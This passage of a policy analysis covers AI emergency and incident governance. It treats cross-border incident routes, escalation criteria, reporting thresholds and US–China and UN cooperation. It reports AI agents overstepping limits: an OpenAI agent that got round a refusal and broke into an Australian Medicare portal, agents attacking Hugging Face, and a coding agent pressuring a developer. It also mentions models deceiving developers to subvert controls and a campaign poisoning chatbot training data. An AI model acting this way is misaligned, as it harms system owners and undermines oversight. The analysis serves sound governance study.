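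For most of the emergencies that analysts describe, resilience is the better first investment because it helps against open-weight models, foreign developers and unidentified attackers, which are all hard to stop at the source. The exception is the most extreme loss of control. Gruetzemacher thinks that stronger physical safeguards could let people regain control, at great cost, in some cases where they otherwise never could. If he is wrong, governments would have to stop anyone from building or releasing a system that could cause such a loss. A British ban would cover Google DeepMind's work in London, but not companies in California or China.

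### Adoption in Britain and the United States

Britain has not adopted the centre's main proposals. The government that took office in 2024 had promised rules for developers of the most powerful models, but by September 2026 it had not introduced a bill. The Tony Blair Institute describes a disagreement over whether to create a frontier AI regulator soon or leave it to a later bill and perhaps give ministers interim powers. Interim powers would be quicker to create, but Parliament would grant them before deciding what permanent limits they needed.

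In July 2026 the Cabinet Office asked for views on a coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act. The review could be a simpler way to make emergency powers usable against AI companies. For instance, ministers might draft regulations in advance and agree with Parliament when to use them. The Cabinet Office progress report that announced the call for views discusses AI among longer-term challenges, such as deepfakes and a loss of trust, but does not connect it to the review.

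The US federal government and leading AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so officials cannot use it to make a company hand over information or suspend a model. The June order remains the clearest case of the federal government restricting a model, and it depended on an export law.

### Did the analysts influence the measures?

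Think tanks often propose something that a government later does, but the government may have had the idea already. The evidence of influence is stronger if the official text cites the think tank or uses wording found only in its proposal, or if records show that its staff helped write the text.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models meets the last of these tests. Markus Anderljung, a director at the think tank GovAI, helped to draft it as a vice-chair. Under the code, companies describe levels of risk based on what their models can do, and estimate when they might build a model beyond the highest level they have reached. GovAI had long worked on such policies, but several AI companies had also published their own, and many other people commented on the drafts. Finding out which clauses Anderljung changed would require comparing the successive drafts with the submitted comments.

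In China, the order of events suggests that experts' proposals may have influenced the government. In September 2024 a group of AI experts, including the Chinese scholars Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan, called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. TC260 published its draft emergency guidelines that December, and the National Emergency Response Plan included AI security in February 2025. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should establish early warning and emergency response for AI.

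Prominent experts may well have influenced these decisions, but TC260 may have started its work before the statement, since three months is a short time for a committee to begin and publish a technical draft. The guidelines also take their ten categories from a 2023 Chinese national standard and their four phases from China's Emergency Response Law. The paper by Zhang and colleagues discusses both the plan and the final guidelines as already issued, so it could have influenced only later rules.

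The American and British cases look more like coincidence. Wasil and colleagues called for federal plans a year before the AI Action Plan, but the Action Plan extends the government's existing cyber playbooks and does not set up the emergency unit they wanted. In Britain, the review of the Civil Contingencies Act followed the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's report by less than a year, but the government reviews the Act about every five years, and the previous review was in 2022.

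In Britain, the clearest influence ran from the government to the centre, which modelled its framework on the government's approach to biological security and asked for an AI Security Strategy to match the existing Biological Security Strategy. If ministers publish one, the resemblance will not by itself prove that they took the idea from the centre. Better evidence would be an AI bill that includes the centre's more specific proposals, such as a power to restrict access to a model during a crisis, and published government papers that identify the source of those proposals.

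## How are AI risks that cross borders analysed?

A government can make little use of even a well-drafted emergency power if it learns of an incident three months late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by the Australian government, and the company did not tell the government until September. The records needed to detect the break-in were on OpenAI's computers, which Australian officials could not access.

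When a risk crosses borders, it helps to ask who can see the problem, who suffers the harm and who can stop it. If they are all within one government's reach, that government can act alone. More often they are in different countries, and some of them are companies.

### Five routes across a border

| Route | Who sees the problem first | Who suffers | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People abroad use a developer's service | The developer | Targets in any country | The developer or its government |
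| A developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) | Often nobody, until an attack | Targets in any country | The developer before release, only defenders afterwards |
| An attack spreads through shared software or networks | The first victims | Everyone with the same weakness | Whoever can repair the software, and users who install the repair |
| A disease or a financial panic spreads | A clinic or bank regulator where it starts | Eventually most countries | The first country if it acts early, later each country for itself |
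| Rival states misread each other | Each government sees only its own side | Both rivals and their neighbours | The rivals |

An AI developer can monitor how customers in any country use its service. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a state-sponsored group linked to China that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic noticed the group and disrupted its campaign. The targeted countries were relying on a foreign company to look for the attackers and act on what it found.

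Nobody has that view of an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer. Officials in the European exercises found this when FlowGPT's rival appeared.

Attacks through shared software can spread faster than governments can negotiate. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), recounts that an independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying an internet domain name. Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness WannaCry exploited two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Microsoft, thousands of local IT departments and the researcher were therefore best placed to stop the attack.

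If an AI system starts a disease outbreak or a financial panic, shutting down the system will soon have no effect on its spread. A virus designed with AI, for example, passes from person to person like any other virus.

The danger between rival states is often that one will wrongly blame the other. If participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had blamed China for the attack by rogue AI agents, two nuclear powers might have fought over an attack that neither had launched.

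### The Medicare breach

The Australian case is unusually well documented because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by the Australian Computer Society, reconstructs the events from those messages.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent got into the portal's server without a password, read parts of its program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

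The prime minister's office heard about this 92 days later:

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's record to its email to Services Australia (10 September) | At least 29 days |
| Email to the prime minister's office (19 September) | 9 days |

OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It began that review after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It might not have looked without that attack. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email.

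Kwon said the next delay occurred because the company wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it better to tell people early, even with partial information. The Australian response supports this view, because Services Australia took the portal offline on the day it confirmed the weakness. Such a simple precaution would have been worth taking in August on suspicion alone.

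OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They confirmed the weakness the following Tuesday, rated its impact as low and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national digital intelligence agency. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up earlier that year, heard on 19 September, after a minister's aide asked whether anyone had told it. The aide suggested telling the institute because people would ask when it was told.

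The nine-day delay did little harm here because the agency was already repairing a minor weakness. In an attack that spread as fast as WannaCry, the emergency would have been over in less than nine days.

Services Australia had an inbox for reports, a round-the-clock security team and a way to reach the Signals Directorate. But Australia had no compulsory reporting scheme for AI-related cyber incidents, though the government is now considering one and OpenAI says it would welcome it. OpenAI evidently had no agreed contact in Canberra, and officials had no rule about when an incident involving a foreign AI system should go to the AI Safety Institute.

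iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a related gap that an earlier audit found. The agency's own plans said it could not legally make other organisations share information about breaches involving credentials it had issued. This gap did not determine the outcome of the Medicare case, since OpenAI found no sign that its agent had taken credentials. But the audit also shows why a legal duty to report may not be enough to ensure prompt reporting. Services Australia had to report its own serious data breaches to the privacy regulator, and in 117 of 165 cases (71%) it took 50 or more days to do so after learning of the breach. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 29 days.

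The break-in was small. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reports that policy experts think the case may lead Australia to toughen the AI laws it is preparing for 2027. Those laws will have to define which incidents a company must report, which is difficult.

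### Eight criteria for escalation

Gomez and colleagues, most of them at Arcadia Impact, where researchers also carried out the capability-planning pilot, tried to write such a definition for international use. They drew on existing AI laws and on rules from public health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety. An official takes each incident through eight criteria:

1. Did AI help to cause it?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as some exclude military systems?
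3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, whether or not anyone has been hurt.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
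6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that reveals a weakness elsewhere?

"Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents, escalating five, issuing alerts for two and discarding three.

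One of the five concerned Grok, xAI's chatbot. Thousands of users, acting independently, used it to make sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak it produced about 6,700 an hour. AI clearly helped to cause the harm, and no exclusion or condition for immediate escalation applied. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, which is too low. But the fourth criterion groups the images because they share a cause, and Gomez and colleagues judged that the group reached level 4 or 5. The harm also crossed borders, so they escalated it.

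That severity score rested on the assessors' judgement that regulators had treated the case as severe, and another team following the same steps could have stopped at an alert. Gomez and colleagues report that, measured against the scale's written descriptions, the images reached no higher than level 3 in any category of harm. The scale barely covers distress or loss of dignity, and it has no way of adding up several kinds of moderate harm.

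One alert covered Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords. The actual harm was rated level 2 or 3. An attacker who had found the database first could have done harm at level 4 or 5, so the incident met the near-miss criterion.

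The discarded incidents included an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The police had disrupted it, one of the accused already knew some toxicology, and nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The incident fails at the first gate, which requires AI to have played a causal role. But proof of that role might be in a chat history held by an AI developer in another country, and discarding the case removes a reason to ask for it. It would be safer to mark the case "unresolved" until the developer has answered.

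Gomez and colleagues did not test the criteria on the Medicare breach, and the result would depend on what counts as escaping a developer's control. If an agent that works its way round a refusal has done so, the breach would be escalated directly. Otherwise, it would be a low-severity near miss and receive an alert. An alert seems more likely, because Gomez and colleagues gave one to the coding agent that tried to shame a software developer into accepting its changes.

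The test is small, with only ten incidents, and the people who wrote the criteria also chose and scored them. It shows whether the criteria identify serious incidents, but not how many trivial ones they would also flag to other countries. If countries exchanged an alert for every exposed database, officials would soon stop reading them. The exercise is more convincing as a way to find faults in existing laws.

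### Four flaws in the rules

Gomez and colleagues found that most AI reporting rules apply only after harm that the person reporting cannot see. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights from a developer in California. The developer sees the theft, but any attack will happen later, on someone else's computers and perhaps in another country. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to harm, such as death or injury. However, the law does require a company to report a model that deceives the company to get around its controls, even if no one has been hurt.

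Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm occurs if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the harm. The second condition requires an estimate of how likely the harm is, and experts on AI risk disagree greatly about such probabilities. A short list of events that always trigger escalation, such as the theft of a model's weights, would be easier to apply in an emergency.

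Existing AI laws also assess incidents one at a time. A regulator who judged each Grok image separately would never have found a severe incident, no matter how many images users made.

Other thresholds are hard to test. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident includes a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. To use that definition, a company would have to list all those obligations, decide what breaches each one and find signs of a breach in its own data. SB 53 sets clear figures, but they are so high that a breach causing documented psychological harm among 10,000 people could fall below them.

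Finally, some harm happens continuously rather than in distinct incidents. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Escalating every such case would set off constant alarms, but officials would never investigate if no case were escalated. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance and escalating when harm exceeds it, as banks do with fraud losses. OpenAI's figures imply roughly 700 million weekly users, so a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would mean about 200,000 more people and would justify an investigation.

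It would not show that the chatbot was to blame. Any group of 700 million people includes many who are mentally ill, and some may turn to a chatbot because of their illness. Companies also use different categories, so regulators could not yet combine OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's.

These flaws stem from a conflict of interest. For most kinds of AI incident, the developer sees the danger first and has the least reason to report it. Compulsory reporting could address this, but it would miss some cross-border campaigns. Pravda, a network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence, published false stories so that AI models would learn from them. In one audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. Journalists, intelligence agencies and independent auditors uncovered the campaign. Gomez and colleagues conclude that developers could not have found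 it even by pooling all their data.

### Four sets of thresholds

The two AI laws look weaker beside older rules from finance and health. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer failures at financial companies. The International Health Regulations bind members of the World Health Organization (WHO). Gomez and colleagues give these thresholds:

| Rules | What triggers a report | Must harm come first? |
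|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage; also a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls | Usually |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident", such as serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Usually |
| DORA | Measures include over 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, over 24 hours' disruption, two or more EU states affected, or losses above €100,000 | Yes, but moderate disruption is enough |
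| International Health Regulations | Any case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza | One case is enough |

DORA's financial threshold is thousands of times lower than California's. DORA also requires companies to combine incidents that share a root cause, so a bank cannot avoid reporting a faulty update by treating the disruption at each branch as a separate event.

The health list is the quickest to use, but it covers only dangers already identified. COVID-19, as a new disease, could not have been on it. A fixed list for AI would also need a rule for unforeseen dangers, such as a duty to report any event in which an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission.

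None of the four would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because nobody died, the portal was not a bank, and the server was outside the EU. Even if SB 53 had applied, the report would have gone to an office in California. A national reporting law helps a foreign victim only if the authority that receives the report has to pass it on.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets out how providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, must report serious incidents. The EU's 2026 Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 is in a separate chapter, on monitoring systems after their release, so it is unclear whether the delay covers it. The article may have little effect before the new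 dates anyway, because it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which the Commission can already enforce.

### Does cooperation need a crisis?

Filling these gaps between countries would require an agreement, and Wilkinson and colleagues think a binding one is nearly impossible at present. The United States sees no reason to restrict its own industry by treaty when it could pass a law at home. China will not let outsiders inspect confidential model weights and training, which would be necessary to verify an agreement. Smaller powers want access to the technology more than they want to regulate it. A serious AI crisis might change this by making inaction seem worse to leaders than cooperation.

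They draw on three earlier crises. In 2008 banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once. Governments understood how the panic spread, and finance ministries and central banks already had the authority to act. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, and regulators agreed new bank capital requirements, known as Basel III. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

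WannaCry changed much less. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and the world about $8 billion. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but no international institution had the authority or procedures to build on the shock. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack clarified which targets states should consider off-limits, but they also note that UN experts had drafted the relevant norms by 2015, two years before the attack. The attack can therefore at most have strengthened those norms.

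COVID-19 produced less international cooperation than its scale or urgency would suggest. Official figures record more than seven million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19 to 36 million. Countries argued about the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and chose widely different policies. The WHO could advise them but not make them cooperate. Even the Pandemic Agreement that followed omits important commitments, such as fair access to vaccines, or makes them non-binding.

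Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, technical experts have authority in the field, and institutions for cooperation already exist. If each condition had an even chance of being met, independently of the others, only one crisis in 16 would meet all four.

AI incidents so far have tended not to meet the second condition. An American company's agent broke into an Australian portal, and a Chinese-linked group used an American model to spy on other countries. Each incident had an obvious party to blame. A loss-of-control incident might threaten everyone equally, but in its first few days it could look like an attack by a rival. The dispute over COVID-19's origins suggests that such early suspicions can last for years.

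The paper's three cases were picked because they differed, so they cannot show how often crises lead to agreements. That would require counting the crises that produced no agreement and the agreements reached without a crisis. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, one of the paper's own examples, seems to have needed no crisis. American officials had drafted its limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, years before countries adopted them. Political support grew in the meantime, and Wilkinson and colleagues mention no disaster that produced it.

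In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist in Britain, argue that building safeguards before a disaster is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage. They also argue that a world that starts building them only after the first AI crisis will already have failed.

Wilkinson and colleagues would agree with much of that. They do not want a crisis, and they advise governments to draft agreements now, give AI security institutes a formal role in emergencies and set up private channels between officials. They differ from Chesterman and Hall on what states can achieve before a crisis. Chesterman and Hall think a group of willing countries could start an international AI agency without waiting for the United States or China, while Wilkinson and colleagues expect binding rules only after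 a shock. Governments can prepare drafts and contacts whichever view is right. But the argument for relying on a crisis fails for the worst cases of losing control of AI, because there might be no governments left to negotiate.

### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed on one such preparation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced it after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side. Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese text uses the term "AI", while the American text uses President Trump's preferred term, "SI", for "super intelligence". ABC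 News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

Participants in all four of RAND's Robot Insurgency sessions had wanted a channel like this. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why such a channel might help. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement defines an incident and who staffs each end of the channel.

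The Medicare case also suggests that a government may not know what its own developers' agents have done, whereas during the Cold War each government knew where its own missiles were. If an OpenAI agent had broken into a Chinese power company in June 2026, Beijing could have called Washington that day, and American officials might truthfully have said they knew nothing about it. OpenAI may not have known until August. The channel will therefore work much better if each country first requires its developers to monitor their agents and report incidents quickly.

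Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this. By late November, the two governments had agreed to have a channel but had not publicly detailed its purpose or said who would answer.

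A broader agreement looks unlikely. Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considered an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A channel for incidents requires much less of either side, since neither has to give up a model or admit an inspector.

### The United Nations

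Countries outside these talks have a seat at the UN. In 2025 the General Assembly set out the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel was due to present a preliminary report.

Chesterman and Hall, who both served on the UN advisory body on AI, value the Dialogue because every country takes part, but they concede that it moves slowly. Wilkinson and colleagues are more critical and warn that consensus tends to produce only what the least willing state will accept. The UN also cannot make powerful states or companies comply.

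These weaknesses matter less for the scientific panel, which can inform governments without binding them. Its work overlaps with the *International AI Safety Report*, but a UN body may have more influence with countries that had little part in that report. For emergencies, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies write procedures for cross-border AI incidents. These could specify in advance, for example, which official in each country receives a warning and how quickly they must reply.

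### States without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier developer to question or restrain. They can still reduce the harm at home, as Australia did when it took the Medicare portal offline. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, asked officials to move the portal's data to a newer, better-protected government site.

A country that hosts data centres has some influence because it can order them to disconnect a customer, but its control is incomplete. In November 2026 the United States tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in third countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. US officials may therefore decide who can use a data centre with these chips, even if the host government has built its AI strategy around it.

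A country can also require any AI company that serves its residents to report incidents there. Whether the company complies may depend on the size of the market. If reporting costs $5 million a year and the company earns $2 million a year in the country, it might leave. If ten similar countries accept the same report, the company would lose $20 million a year by leaving all of them, while the cost of complying might rise only slightly. Smaller states therefore gain more from agreeing on one form and one set of thresholds than from each writing a stricter law.

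Chesterman and Hall's proposed agency could maintain those common standards. It would also collect evidence, help governments train specialists and give them a trusted place to share information about dangerous models. Chesterman and Hall name Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states among the countries that could start the agency. They would build it on the international network of AI institutes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a forum led by the United States instead. That would bring in the country with the most power over frontier developers, but Chesterman and Hall object that companies should not set the terms.

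An agency that did not include the United States could not force an American developer to hand over its records, but it could receive a report from one member and warn the others the same day. For a weakness in software that many governments use, that would be much better than an email to a public inbox. Members could start with a shared list of telephone numbers.
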